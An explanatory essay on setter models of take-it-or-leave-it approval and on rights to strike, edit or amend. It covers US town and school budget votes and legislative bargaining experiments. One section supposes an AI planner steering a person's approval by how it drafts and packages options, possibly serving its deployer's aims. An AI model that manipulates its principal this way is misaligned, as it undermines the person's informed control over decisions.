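# Rights to amend, edit or strike parts of a plan, as remedies for take-it-or-leave-it approval

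## Take-it-or-leave-it approval and the rights that could replace it

In many decisions, one party drafts a plan and another must consent before it takes effect. For example, a school board writes a budget and residents vote on it, or a contractor draws up a renovation and the homeowner agrees to it. When the second party can only accept or reject the whole plan, the arrangement is take-it-or-leave-it approval. Political economists have argued since the late 1970s that this is often a weak safeguard, even though nothing happens without consent, because the drafter can move the outcome far towards their own preference and still get approval. The obvious remedies are rights to amend the plan, strike parts of it or edit it. How much of the drafter's advantage such a right removes depends on exactly what it permits and whether the drafter expected it.

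### The setter model

The standard account comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which challenged a common assumption in public finance that majority voting delivers the level of spending the median voter likes best. That result requires competing proposals. If anyone can propose an alternative, a figure too far from the median voter's preference loses to a nearer one. In a budget referendum, a school superintendent or a bureau proposes a single figure, and voters can choose only between it and a fallback set by law. They cannot hold out for the figure they prefer, because nobody will propose it.

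The proposer is whoever drafts the plan. Political scientists call the proposer the "agenda setter", hence the name setter model. The approver is the person or body whose consent the plan needs. The status quo is what happens if the approver rejects the plan, which may differ from the present state of affairs. In a budget vote, for example, it may be zero spending. Each party has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best. Its preferences are single-peaked if it likes outcomes less the further they are from the ideal point in either direction. This condition ranks only outcomes on the same side of the peak, as the formal definition in *Single-Peakedness Does Not Prevent Leapfrogging under Abstention* (2026) makes explicit, so it does not determine whether someone whose ideal is 40 would prefer 20 or 70. A worked example therefore needs one more assumption, and the simplest is that a party's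 loss equals the distance between the outcome and its ideal point.

Suppose the plan is a budget, the status quo is 0, the approver's ideal is 40 and the proposer's ideal is 100. Rejection leaves the approver with a loss of 40, and any budget from 0 to 80 leaves it with a loss no larger than that, so it accepts anything in that range. The proposer knows that 100 would fail and asks for 80. (At exactly 80 the approver is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal assume it accepts in such cases, and a cautious proposer could ask for 79.) The approver ends up no better off than if it had refused. The proposer's advantage, meaning the distance in its favour between the outcome and what the approver would have chosen, is 40.

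In general, if the status quo is *q*, the approver's ideal is *a* and the proposer's ideal is *p*, with *q* < *a* < *p*, the approver accepts anything between *q* and 2*a* − *q*, and the outcome is the smaller of *p* and 2*a* − *q*. With a status quo of 30 instead of 0, an approver whose ideal is 40 accepts only budgets from 30 to 50, so the proposer gets 50 and its advantage shrinks from 40 to 10. Each unit by which the status quo falls lets the proposer get one more unit, until it reaches its own ideal. A proposer with a lower ideal does less harm. With the status quo at 0, a proposer whose ideal was 60 would ask for 60, which the approver would prefer to the status quo. If the status quo were already 60, above the approver's ideal, a proposer who wanted 100 could not raise it.

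Romer and Rosenthal drew some conclusions from this that seem odd. Voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without their approval, because that tax raises the fallback and so weakens the threat. If a highway department wants to spend as much as possible, then the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one it can get approved, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would size the new bridge without regard to the old. Zero-base budgeting, which periodically returns a programme's funding to zero pending review, was meant to discipline agencies, but it may strengthen them where legislators would find ending the programme unacceptable.

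The model assumes a single issue, a single vote and a proposer who knows what the approver will accept. The approver can do much better when the proposer lacks that knowledge. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) study a proposer who is unsure of the approver's ideal point and may offer a menu. Under some conditions, the proposer does best to let the approver pick anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, and the approver then often gets exactly what it wants. This holds, for example, when the approver's ideal point is more likely to be close to the status quo than to the proposer's ideal. If it is more likely to be close to the proposer's ideal, the proposer may do best to offer only that ideal.

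Allowing repeated proposals on several issues works against the approvers when they decide by majority. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agenda setter who can make several proposals, adapting each to what has already passed, gets its favourite outcome in a wide class of problems, even when voters foresee the later proposals. The result depends on different majorities passing different proposals, so it does not carry over to a single approver, who will reject any further change once the outcome reaches their ideal point.

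### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal had an unusually clean test in Oregon, where school districts had to win a referendum to spend more than a statutory amount. That amount was based on each district's finances in 1916, raised by 6% a year, so the fallback if a vote failed varied widely between districts for reasons outside the control of the officials who wrote the budgets. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools at all, and in some a failed vote closed them for several months.

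Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They modelled proposed spending per pupil as a function of family income, the tax cost to a typical household, the number of pupils per family and the fallback. They also estimated the threshold below which the fallback could not keep schools open, at about $211 per pupil. Districts whose fallback, as voters perceived it, was just under the threshold proposed 14.3% more than otherwise similar districts just over it. The average proposal was $957, so the difference is more than $100 per pupil. The 14.3% estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, and the reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 25%.

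Other parts of the study fit the simple model less well. Above the threshold, proposals rose with the fallback, whereas the model predicts a fall under full certainty and leaves the direction open when turnout is uncertain. Voters also behaved almost as if state aid to their schools did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this ignorance raised proposals by about 30%, twice the effect of the threshold, so it accounted for part of the proposers' advantage in Oregon. The proposers, in turn, did not know exactly how large a budget voters would accept. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, and of the 42 that failed, 16 put the same figure to the voters again and three raised it.

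Two of the three investigators had devised the theory, so outside evidence is useful. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986, concludes that large districts did the same, using low fallbacks and implied school closures to get more spending than voters wanted. Size also seems to matter in New York, where Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that, among 544 districts in 1975–76, large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. The most telling evidence comes from a change in Oregon law, which from 1987 through 1990 guaranteed each district at least the previous year's nominal spending if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to use the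 fallback as a threat.

The safety net changed the status quo, much like the move from 0 to 30 in the example. It gave voters no new power over the text of the budget.

### Six rights, from weakest to strongest

The other way to help the approver is to leave the status quo unchanged and give the approver more rights. The table lists these rights in rough order of strength, with the result of each in the base example (status quo 0, approver's ideal 40, proposer's ideal 100).

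| Right | What the approver may do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole | Accept or refuse the plan as it stands | 80 |
| Strike parts | Remove items and keep the rest, writing nothing new | 30 or 50 if the plan is an item of 50 plus an item of 30; 80 if it is a single item |
| Reduce amounts | Lower any figure | 40 |
| Edit within limits | Change the plan up to some bound, here 20 in either direction | 60, or 80 if the proposer allows for the edit |
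| Amend freely | Replace any part with something else | 40 |
| Write a rival plan | Put forward a complete plan, whether or not the proposer has drafted one | 40 |

How much the right to strike helps the approver depends on how the plan is divided. Suppose the approver's ideal is 40 and the proposer's plan of 80 consists of an item of 50 and an item of 30. The approver can strike either one and finish 10 away from its ideal, instead of 40 away if it accepted the whole plan. If the plan had four items of 20, the approver could strike two and reach 40 exactly. With a single item of 80, it could only accept or reject the whole plan. These examples also assume that the remaining items still work without the struck ones, which is more plausible for budget lines than for the steps in building a house.

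Once the approver can reduce amounts, it no longer matters how the proposer has divided the plan, because the approver can cut any figure above 40 to 40. Some American governors have item vetoes that only let them strike items, while others can also reduce amounts. But neither power lets the approver increase an amount. If the proposer had wanted 10 and drafted 10, the approver would have wanted more, but its best option would have been to accept, since it still prefers 10 to 0.

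A right to edit within limits ranks above a right to reduce because it lets the approver raise amounts as well as lower them, and it may also cover wording. It still achieves less in this case. If the approver can change the amount by at most 20, they can turn a draft of 80 into 60. But a proposer who expects the cut will draft 100, and the approver will reduce it to 80 and consent, because 80 is no worse than nothing. Any fixed limit fails in the same way if the proposer can pad the draft by as much as the approver can remove.

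The right to amend freely has no such bound. With one approver, it brings the outcome to 40 whether the draft was above or below that, but only if there is a draft. A proposer whose ideal is 10 would rather submit nothing, because it loses 10 if the status quo of 0 stands and 30 if the approver amends its plan to 40. An approver with the right to write a rival plan need not wait for a draft, but it must do all the drafting itself, which is usually the work it had handed to the proposer. The example leaves out this work because finding and writing down the number 40 takes no effort.

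### An AI system as the proposer

A person who asks an AI system to plan a piece of work, and must approve the plan before the system acts on it, is in the same position as the Oregon voter, because the system chooses which option to put forward and how to package it. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review layer for AI agents that work in a computer's command line. The agent submits a draft email, plan or piece of code, then waits while a person reviews, edits and approves it in a browser. That person has something close to a right to amend freely. Someone who can only approve or decline has the weakest right in the table. Drafting influences decisions even where people have the final say. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) quotes a manager who said of workplace AI that the system's recommendation "becomes the starting point".

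The fallback matters here as it did in Oregon. A person who declines the plan usually has to do the work themselves or go without, so someone with little time or skill has a poor fallback and will accept a wide range of plans. The planner may also know more than the person about what will happen if the plan is rejected. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends the setter model to the case where only the proposer knows what follows a rejection. The approver must then treat the proposal as evidence about what would follow, and the proposer has reason to draft it with that in mind.

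The comparison is imperfect in at least two ways. One is that a person can reject a plan and ask for another within seconds, so rejection often leads to a new draft rather than the status quo. This makes the threat behind the first draft weaker than the threat of a school closure.

The more serious difference is that Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent wants a larger budget, whereas an AI planner may have no settled preference about the outcome. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight language models trade-offs over matters such as shutdown, oversight and computing resources. They found meaningful coherence in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic, and no detectable trade-off in 26. Some of the 30 models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reversed their choice between a short-term and a long-term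 option when the order of the two changed. By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that they shared similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. But a preference about which task to do is quite different from a preference about how someone else's plan should turn out. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is closer to the latter, finding that attitudes to risk differ enough between models to imply different investment portfolios for the person who delegates the choice. On present evidence, it seems safer to expect leanings that vary with the model and the wording than a consistent preference for one ideal point. A system may also carry the aims of the company that deploys it, and those can be quite settled.

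A planner can miss the approver's ideal by mistake. Language models often have to infer what a person wants from a description in ordinary words, and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the valuations they derive this way do not agree with one another. Suppose the approver's ideal is 40, but the planner infers 65 and drafts that. Under take-it-or-leave-it approval, the approver accepts 65 because it is below 80 and so better than nothing. The right to edit within limits works better here than against the scheming proposer, because the planner has not padded the draft to absorb the edit. With a bound of 20, the approver brings the plan down to 45.

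## What the right to amend does when there is one approver

In the base example, an unrestricted right to amend moves the outcome from 80 to 40 and removes the proposer's advantage. The status quo also stops mattering, because the approver no longer has to compare the draft with what happens if it refuses. If voters could write in a smaller bridge, a highway department could not use a crumbling bridge to win approval for an extravagant new one.

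This strong claim rests on four premises: the approver knows what it wants and which plans would work, it can amend with little effort or expense, the amended plan is the one that takes effect, and the proposer brings a plan. Each premise can fail, and in the simple model we can work out the loss from each failure.

### When amending takes effort

Suppose the approver dislikes the effort of amending a draft as much as an outcome 10 units from its ideal of 40. If it amends the draft to 40, its loss is 10. If it rejects the draft, its loss is 40. Accepting a draft of 50 also gives it a loss of 10, so it has no reason to amend. It would amend a draft of 60, because accepting that would give it a loss of 20. The proposer therefore asks for 50 and has an advantage of 10, equal to the approver's loss from amending.

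If amending costs *c*, the outcome in the earlier notation is the smallest of *p*, *a* + *c* and 2*a* − *q*. The right to amend helps only if using it costs the approver less than keeping the status quo. If amending costs 40 or more, the proposer gets 80 again. If the status quo is 35, the approver will refuse anything above 45 even without the right to amend, so having the right at a cost of 10 adds nothing.

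Only the extra effort of amending matters. A homeowner has to read the contractor's drawings before either refusing or changing them, but redrawing the kitchen is additional work. It also matters whether the effort is fixed. Suppose the effort of amending is equivalent to losing half a unit for every unit changed. An approver facing a draft of 50 would then lose 10 by accepting it and 5 by amending it to 40, so it would amend. It would do the same with every other draft between 40 and 100, so the proposer gains nothing by asking for more than 40. Fixed effort, such as attending a meeting, protects the proposer much better than effort that grows with the size of the change.

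If the proposer knows that the cost of amending is 10, the approver never amends. The proposer asks for 50 and gets it, but would have got 80 if the approver had no right to amend. A record with few amendments is therefore weak evidence that the right is useless. Amendments do occur if the proposer is unsure of the cost. Suppose it is equally likely to be 4 or 20. A draft of 44 passes in either case. A draft of 60 passes if the cost is 20 and is amended to 40 if the cost is 4. That averages 50, so a proposer who cares about the average will ask for 60.

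### When the approver cannot amend accurately

Now suppose that amendments take no effort to write but miss the approver's ideal by 15 on average. For instance, the homeowner may be able to judge the contractor's design, but her own attempt at a smaller extension comes out bigger or smaller than she meant. Amending leaves her with an expected loss of 15, so she accepts any draft up to 55, and the proposer asks for 55. If amending also took effort equivalent to a loss of 10, her expected loss would be 25 and the proposer could ask for 65.

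Only the average miss matters here because loss equals distance. If large misses hurt disproportionately, unreliable amendments are worse than the average suggests. For example, if loss is the square of the distance, an approver whose amendments always miss by exactly 15 still accepts drafts up to 55. One whose amendments are perfect half the time and miss by 30 the other half has the same average miss but accepts drafts up to about 61.

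An amendment can also make the plan unworkable. Suppose again that losses equal distance, and that one amendment in four fails and leaves the approver with the status quo of 0. The expected loss from amending is a quarter of 40, or 10, so the proposer can again ask for 50. The status quo matters once more, because the worse it is, the more an approver who is unsure of its own amendments will accept.

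Voters often have little reason to learn enough to amend a plan well. Galletta and Jametti (2015) describe a 2005 paper by Kessler in which citizens stay uninformed because one vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. A single approver lacks that reason to stay uninformed, since its amendment always decides the outcome. It may still find that learning enough is not worth the effort, especially if a proposer who expects amendments withholds what it knows.

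### When the proposer can revise the plan or withhold it

The right to amend is worth little if the proposer can rewrite the amended plan and the approver can then only accept or reject the result. In that case, the outcome returns to 80.

A proposer can also respond to the right to amend by bringing no plan. Political scientists call this gatekeeping, and Denzau and Mackay analysed it in 1983 for legislative committees that control which bills reach the floor. Suppose the status quo is 60, with the approver's ideal still at 40 and the proposer's at 100. The approver would amend any plan to 40, leaving the proposer with a loss of 60, whereas bringing nothing leaves it with a loss of 40. The proposer therefore brings nothing, and the outcome stays at 60 despite the approver's unlimited right to amend, the same outcome as under take-it-or-leave-it approval.

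Sometimes the right to amend leaves the approver worse off. The proposer whose ideal is 10 submits nothing because it fears an amendment to 40. Under take-it-or-leave-it approval, it would have proposed 10, which is 10 units better for the approver than the status quo of 0. The approver would therefore gain by promising not to amend, provided the proposer believed the promise. The problem arises only when the proposer's ideal is less than halfway from the status quo to the approver's ideal. A proposer whose ideal is 25, for example, would still submit a plan, because it prefers 40 to 0.

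The approver can even be better off here when amending isn't free. If amending added 25 to its loss, it would accept a draft of 15, which the proposer, whose ideal is 10, would prefer to the status quo. The approver would then lose 25, rather than the 40 it would lose with free amendment.

Annual budgets are less open to gatekeeping than most plans, because last year's appropriation runs out. Under the Vermont Legislature's *Budget to be voted*, residents at each annual school meeting must vote the sums they consider necessary, so a school board cannot avoid a vote by proposing nothing. A board can more easily withhold a new subject. In New Hampshire, according to the New Hampshire Municipal Association's *16 Things Every Citizen Should Know About Town Meetings*, a vote binds the town only if its subject was on the warrant, an agenda that the select board posts in advance. If the board leaves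 a subject out, residents can petition to add it.

### Vermont's meetings and ballots

Vermont has both procedures, sometimes in the same town. Some towns decide budgets by a floor vote, in which residents at the town meeting can change the figures before approving them. Others use the Australian ballot, a secret ballot at the polls on which voters can only vote yes or no. Switchel Philosopher's *Voting Methods at Town Meeting* (2019), a resident's account of local government in Cambridge, Vermont, explains that the town votes on its municipal budget from the floor and on its school budget by ballot. A town has many voters, but when they decide a single figure by majority vote and can amend it freely, the result should be near the median voter's ideal, so the median voter can stand in for the single approver.

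Guenther (2016), in *Voting Alone*, found that moving a Vermont town's school budget to the ballot, where voters cannot amend it, reduced local education spending by about $420 per pupil. If school boards want to spend more than voters do, losing the right to amend should have raised budgets instead. The switch also lowered property taxes, and test scores fell slightly. Guenther surveyed the clerks of Vermont's 237 towns, filled the gaps from archived minutes, and compared changes in towns that switched with changes over the same years in towns that did not.

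Guenther attributes the drop to secrecy, since parents at an open meeting can see which neighbours vote against the schools. As evidence, he reports that the difference in spending was greatest where students made up a small share of the population, and that the switch had no effect on municipal spending outside the schools. But a town that adopts the ballot gives up open voting and amendment together, so his comparison cannot separate their effects. The loss of amendment might have raised spending while secrecy lowered it by more.

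Boards also have a weaker threat in Vermont than they had in Oregon. The Vermont League of Cities and Towns' *Australian Ballot Budget Rejection* explains that when voters reject a town budget at the ballot, the selectboard has to prepare a revised budget and hold another vote. Failed school budgets also go back to the voters. Where rejection leads to a new draft, the proposer may have little advantage for the right to amend to remove.

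The two procedures also draw different voters. According to the Town of Jericho's *Voter Turnout and Survey Results for Australian Ballot*, the town meeting takes three to six hours and a ballot takes 5 to 15 minutes, so the meeting draws people who can spare the longer time. Rolheiser and Saiz (2020), in *Is Participatory Democracy Representative?*, surveyed Massachusetts town meetings and found that attendees were more likely than other residents to be older, married, white, homeowners and municipal employees.

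Swiss evidence gives some idea of how much attendance might matter. Funk and Litschig (2018), in *Policy Choices in Assembly versus Representative Democracy*, studied 77 communes that changed their form of local legislature, most by replacing a citizens' assembly with an elected parliament. Adopting a parliament raised spending by about 6%, mainly on administration and education. Women and people aged 20 to 40 were under-represented in the surveyed assemblies, which may explain the increase in education spending. Salaries for the new parliament may explain some of the rest. A second analysis, of small communes near a population threshold, was too imprecise to confirm or contradict the result.

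Open meetings may also produce agreement for reasons unrelated to amendment. El Wakil and Strebel (2022) examined 1,400 Swiss decisions on whether municipalities should merge and found consistently larger majorities in assemblies than in popular votes. Merging is close to a yes-or-no question, so amendments seem unlikely to account for much of the gap.

### New Hampshire's two-stage vote

SB2, a New Hampshire law from the mid-1990s, separates the right to amend from the final decision. Residents debate and amend the budget at a "deliberative session", and the whole electorate then votes yes or no at the polls. In three towns whose reports the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript examined, fewer than 3% of registered voters attended the deliberative session. In Bennington, 26 people attended in 2017.

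Those few people become the proposers for everyone else. According to Citizens Count, a New Hampshire voter information group, they can cut an appropriation to nothing. In 2015, 248 voters in the Mascenic school district cut a proposed budget of $19.3 million to $17.7 million. The electorate rejected the reduced budget, and a default budget of about $19 million took effect. If voters chose the figure closer to the one they wanted, the median voter wanted more than the midpoint of $18.35 million, and the amendment had cut too much. A moderator who ran meetings in nearby Rindge from 1972 to 2016 told the newspaper that he could recall no amendment with a great effect overall. That could mean that the right to amend had little effect, or that the boards had already drafted budgets their voters would leave alone.

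The default budget repeats the previous year's appropriations, adjusted for existing obligations and one-time expenses. It therefore gives voters a tolerable fallback, much as Oregon's safety net did. The Monadnock Ledger-Transcript reported that when voters in the Jaffrey-Rindge district turned down a school budget of $27.5 million, the district had to run on just under $27 million. With so small a difference, taking away the right to amend would probably not raise spending much.

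Conservatives had backed SB2 hoping that secret ballots would hold spending down. Jim Rubens, the former state senator who wrote the law, says in Valley News (2024) that this did not happen and that measures pass or fail about as often as before. This is a participant's impression, and the towns that switched were also unusual. *Warrant Article Voting by Official Ballot (aka the Australian Ballot)* notes that SB2 towns grew three times faster than others in the 1990s.

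Other comparisons don't isolate the effect of a right to amend. *A direct test of direct democracy* (Salvino, Tasto and Turnbull, 2012) found no difference in spending patterns between New England's town meetings and its representative governments, but elected councils can usually rewrite a budget too. *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* (2000) found that Swiss cantons that must hold a referendum on new spending had budgets 17% smaller in the median case. That result measures the effect of giving voters a right to reject where they had no say, and it suggests that even the weakest right can restrain a proposer. The case for a right to amend with a single approver therefore still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

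Many Vermonters have decided that the right to amend is not worth the time it takes to attend town meeting. The share of municipalities voting on budgets by Australian ballot rose from 28% in 2019 to 37% in 2025, according to Nicholson and Rodin's *Post-pandemic, more Vermonters are voting by Australian ballot for Town Meeting*. In March 2026, 106 people in the town of Charlotte voted to end the floor vote on its budget (Darr, 2026). Any one of them would have needed a majority of the room to pass an amendment. A single approver also has to spend time to use the right, but can be sure that the amendment will pass.

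## What the right to amend does when several people must agree

A single approver who amends a plan gets the amended plan. In a group that decides by majority, a member's amendment takes effect only if enough of the others prefer it, and any of them can answer it with another. Free amendment does little harm when the group is choosing one figure, such as a town budget, because it should bring the figure close to the median member's ideal. But when the group is dividing a sum of money, every division loses to some other division, so the amending could go on forever. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are dividing $100 by majority vote, and Ann proposes $50 each for herself and Ben. Cara can move an amendment that gives Ben $60 and herself $40, and she and Ben will pass it. Ann can then offer Cara an even split, and Cara will take it.

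Amending stops if waiting is costly. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) modelled this cost in *Bargaining in Legislatures* and compared a closed rule, under which members vote on a proposal as it stands, with an open rule, under which they may amend it before the final vote.

### The closed rule

In the game, an odd number of members, *n*, must divide a sum of 1. Each round begins with a random draw for proposer, in which every member has an equal chance. The proposer names a share for each member and everyone votes. If a majority approves, the members receive those shares and the game ends. If not, a new round begins, and the value of the sum is multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.8, a dollar agreed in the second round is worth 80 cents in the first. The factor can stand for impatience or, in a legislature, for the risk that a member loses the next election before the money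 arrives. If the members never agree, they all get nothing.

Let *v* be a member's expected share at the start of a round, before the draw. If a proposal fails, a new round begins one step later, which is worth δ*v* to each member now, so a member will accept any share of at least δ*v*. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 other votes, so they give δ*v* to each of that many members and nothing to the rest, and keep 1 − δ*v*(*n* − 1)/2. The first proposal therefore passes and the whole sum is divided, so the members' expected shares add up to 1. Since all members are equally likely to propose, *v* is 1/*n*, and the proposer's share is 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

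With five members and δ = 0.8, the proposer must give each supporter 0.16 of the total. The proposer needs two supporters, so keeps 0.68 and leaves the other two members with nothing. In a group of 51 the proposer would keep 0.61, and the proposer's share never falls below half.

The Oregon superintendent had power because the fallback was bad and no one else could make proposals. Here, someone else will probably make the next proposal after a rejection. Members still accept 0.16 because the next proposer may give them nothing.

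The result also assumes a stationary equilibrium, in which members act the same way in every round, whatever has happened before. Without that assumption, members who are patient enough can sustain any division by punishing whoever departs from it, as Squintani explains in the lecture slides *Advanced Economic Theory Models of Elections*. A majority votes down the offender's proposal, and the next proposer gives the offender nothing. In a group of five, this works if δ is above 0.875. The punishment requires members to keep track of everyone's past conduct, which newcomers to a legislature could hardly do.

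### Why amendments cost the proposer and take time

Under the open rule, a second random draw after the proposal picks one of the other members. That member can second the proposal, which brings it to an immediate vote, or move an amendment, which in this game is a complete alternative division. After an amendment, the members vote between the two versions. The winner goes to the next round, when the sum has shrunk by δ and another member can second or amend.

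The proposer must offer supporters more under the open rule than under the closed rule. Under the closed rule, a member who refuses an offer has a one-in-*n* chance of proposing next. Under the open rule, the member picked by the draw can take over the proposer's position at once by moving an amendment. To get that member to second the proposal instead, the proposer has to offer as much as the position would be worth after a round's delay.

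Squintani solves the game for three members. If they are patient, the proposer keeps a share *s* and gives the rest to one partner. A draw then picks one of the other two members with equal probability. The partner, if picked, seconds the plan, while the third member amends it to keep *s* and offer the rest to the same partner. The solution is *s* = (4 − δ²)/(4 + 2δ − δ²). At δ = 0.8, the proposer keeps 0.68, compared with 0.73 under the closed rule.

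The proposer loses much more than that small difference. The proposal has only an even chance of surviving, and if it doesn't, the proposer becomes the one with no share. The proposer can therefore expect 0.40 under the open rule, compared with a certain 0.73 under the closed rule. Delay also destroys a sixth of the sum on average.

The proposer could avoid delay by offering both of the others enough to make them second the plan. With three members, this is better for the proposer when δ is below about 0.73. At δ = 0.5, for instance, the proposer keeps half, gives each of the others a quarter, and the plan passes at once. When δ is higher, members lose less by waiting to amend, so they need larger offers to second the plan. The proposer then does better to satisfy one member and risk an amendment from the other.

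For five members and δ = 0.8, Baron and Ferejohn predict that the proposer asks for 0.52, offers 0.24 to each of two supporters and has a 50% chance of getting the plan approved in the first round.

### Members who would amend a plan but still vote for it

Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, pointed out that the open-rule solution is not unique. Someone who amends a proposal can choose new partners in several ways and need not start with the members who had the worst offers. Each way gives a different equilibrium, but the payoffs differ only slightly.

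*Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) makes a more important correction to Baron and Ferejohn, who had assumed that a member willing to vote for a proposal would also be willing to second it. A member who declines to second can propose their own division, while a member who helps to vote down a seconded proposal only sends the group back to a new draw. Making a proposal is worth more to the member than a new draw, so it takes a larger share to win a seconder than to win a vote. Some members would therefore amend the plan if they had the chance, but will vote for it once someone else has seconded it, to avoid starting again.

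The proposer can therefore offer a large share to a few possible seconders and a small share to enough others to form a majority. With 51 members and δ close to 1, the proposer gives 0.054 to each of seven members, 0.02 to each of another 18, and nothing to the remaining 25. That leaves the proposer 0.27, compared with 0.51 under the closed rule. The right to amend still reduces the proposer's share, but by much less than in the original account, where the proposer had to satisfy 25 seconders and would keep only about 0.06 by Britz and Gersbach's equations.

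The delay is also longer, because the draw picks one of the seven seconders only 14% of the time. The group can expect about six rounds of amendments, compared with one if there were 25 seconders. In groups of nine or more whose members are very patient (δ close to 1), the number of seconders stays close to the square root of the group's size. A group of 101 would have ten seconders and could expect nine rounds of delay. In equally patient groups of up to seven, the original figure of half the other members still holds.

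The effect of the delay depends on the discount factor. The table gives results for 51 members. The figures for discount factors of 0.5 and near 1 come from Britz and Gersbach, and those for 0.95 are calculated from their equations. The last two columns allow for delay and for the chance of an amendment.

| Discount factor | Rule | Share the proposer asks for | Expected rounds of delay | Proposer's expected payoff | Each other member's expected payoff |
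|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Closed | 0.755 | 0 | 0.755 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | Open | 0.471 | 4 | 0.096 | 0.0047 |
| 0.95 | Closed | 0.534 | 0 | 0.534 | 0.0093 |
| 0.95 | Open | 0.345 | 6.1 | 0.060 | 0.0141 |
| Near 1 | Closed | 0.510 | 0 | 0.510 | 0.0098 |
| Near 1 | Open | 0.269 | 6.1 | 0.054 | 0.0189 |

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, the open rule leaves everyone worse off in expectation, because delay uses up two-thirds of the sum. The proposer loses most of a large payoff. A factor of 0.5 is extreme, because every amendment then halves what there is to divide. At 0.95, the other members' expected payoff rises by about half, even though delay uses up nearly a quarter of the sum. When δ is close to 1, delay uses up almost none of the sum, and their expected payoff nearly doubles. At δ = 0.02, the proposer offers every member enough to second the plan, so it passes immediately.

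For a member choosing between the rules before the first draw, however, the open rule can at most match the closed rule's average payoff. That average is always 1/51, because under the closed rule the whole sum is distributed in the first round. The open rule does divide the sum more equally, which protects members against the risk that someone else gets to propose. The members in this model are indifferent to risk, so they would not value that protection, though real members might.

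The model also fixes the size of the sum, so it leaves out the possibility that amendments improve the plan. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) cites Baron's 1991 argument that open rules tend to limit wasteful local spending projects. If amendments remove waste, a group might gain from them despite the delay.

Britz and Gersbach study one family of strategies and do not rule out equilibria with other properties. *Legislative Process with Open Rules* reaches a compatible result for stationary equilibria in general. It finds that equilibria with four groups of members, rather than the three Baron and Ferejohn described, tend to occur in larger legislatures and bring large delay costs.

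Small groups lose less time, so Britz and Gersbach suggest that a large legislature could let a small, representative committee divide the sum under an open rule, and then vote on the result under a closed rule. New Hampshire's SB2 works in roughly this way, except that whoever attends the deliberative session does the amending.

### An experiment with $25

Frechette and colleagues tested the two rules on students at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. They ran four sessions of five students under each rule. Each session had fifteen elections, except the first under each rule, which had ten. In every election the students had $25 to divide. Each student wrote down a proposal, and a die decided which one went up on the blackboard. Every round of delay cut the sum by 20%, which corresponds to δ = 0.8. The students got new identity numbers for each election, so they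 couldn't build up reputations, and their earnings came from four elections drawn at random at the end.

| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Plans passed in the first round | 100% | 96.4% | 50% | 74.5% |

The observed shares are averages for proposals that passed. As predicted, proposers took less under the open rule, and plans took longer to pass. But under both rules, proposers got less than half of what the theory predicts. An equal split would have given everyone $5. Proposers took $3.30 more than that under the closed rule and $1.21 more under the open rule, so by this measure the right to amend cut the proposer's extra share by nearly two-thirds. The theory predicts a cut of one-third, from $12 to $8.

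The students' idea of an acceptable share accounts for much of the shortfall. Under both rules they turned down every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 or more. They seem to have used an equal share as a rule of thumb rather than working out what a further round would be worth. As a result, supporters cost more than the predicted $4 under the closed rule and less than the predicted $6 under the open rule. A proposer who can satisfy people with about $5 each can include more of them, which makes the plan less likely to face an amendment.

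Proposers spread the money more widely under the open rule. In the last five elections, only 4% of open-rule proposals gave two members almost nothing, compared with 65% under the closed rule. This was partly because proposers were reluctant to ask for much. Those who left out two members under the open rule asked for $8.48 for themselves on average, which Frechette and colleagues estimate was worth $5.03 after allowing for amendments. Giving everyone at least $4 was worth $6.14 to the proposer. But a proposer who kept $15 and gave two supporters $5 each could have expected more than $7, because the students readily seconded and accepted proposals that gave them $5.

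The results also bear on Britz and Gersbach's distinction between seconding and voting. Their equations imply that a student in this game who was offered between about $3.30 and $6.10 should have amended the proposal if picked, but voted for it if somebody else seconded it. Students instead treated the two decisions as one. They seconded 33 of 35 offers between $4 and $5, and 95% of those who chose to amend a proposal voted against it when another student seconded it. This is some evidence against the theory's account of how people vote, though the proposer gains nothing from the distinction in a group of five. Nobody seems to have tested it in a group large enough for the proposer to gain from it.

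Longer practice might increase the effect of the right to amend. In a second experiment, Frechette and colleagues ran 25 closed-rule elections per session and included a sixth participant, a graduate student who followed a script and made increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, the average proposer asked for $12.05, compared with $9.22 at the same stage of the first experiment. They ran no open-rule sessions of that length, so it is unclear whether the gap between the rules would have widened. Even experienced students rejected shares of $4 to $4.50, which makes it unlikely that proposers would ever get the predicted $17.

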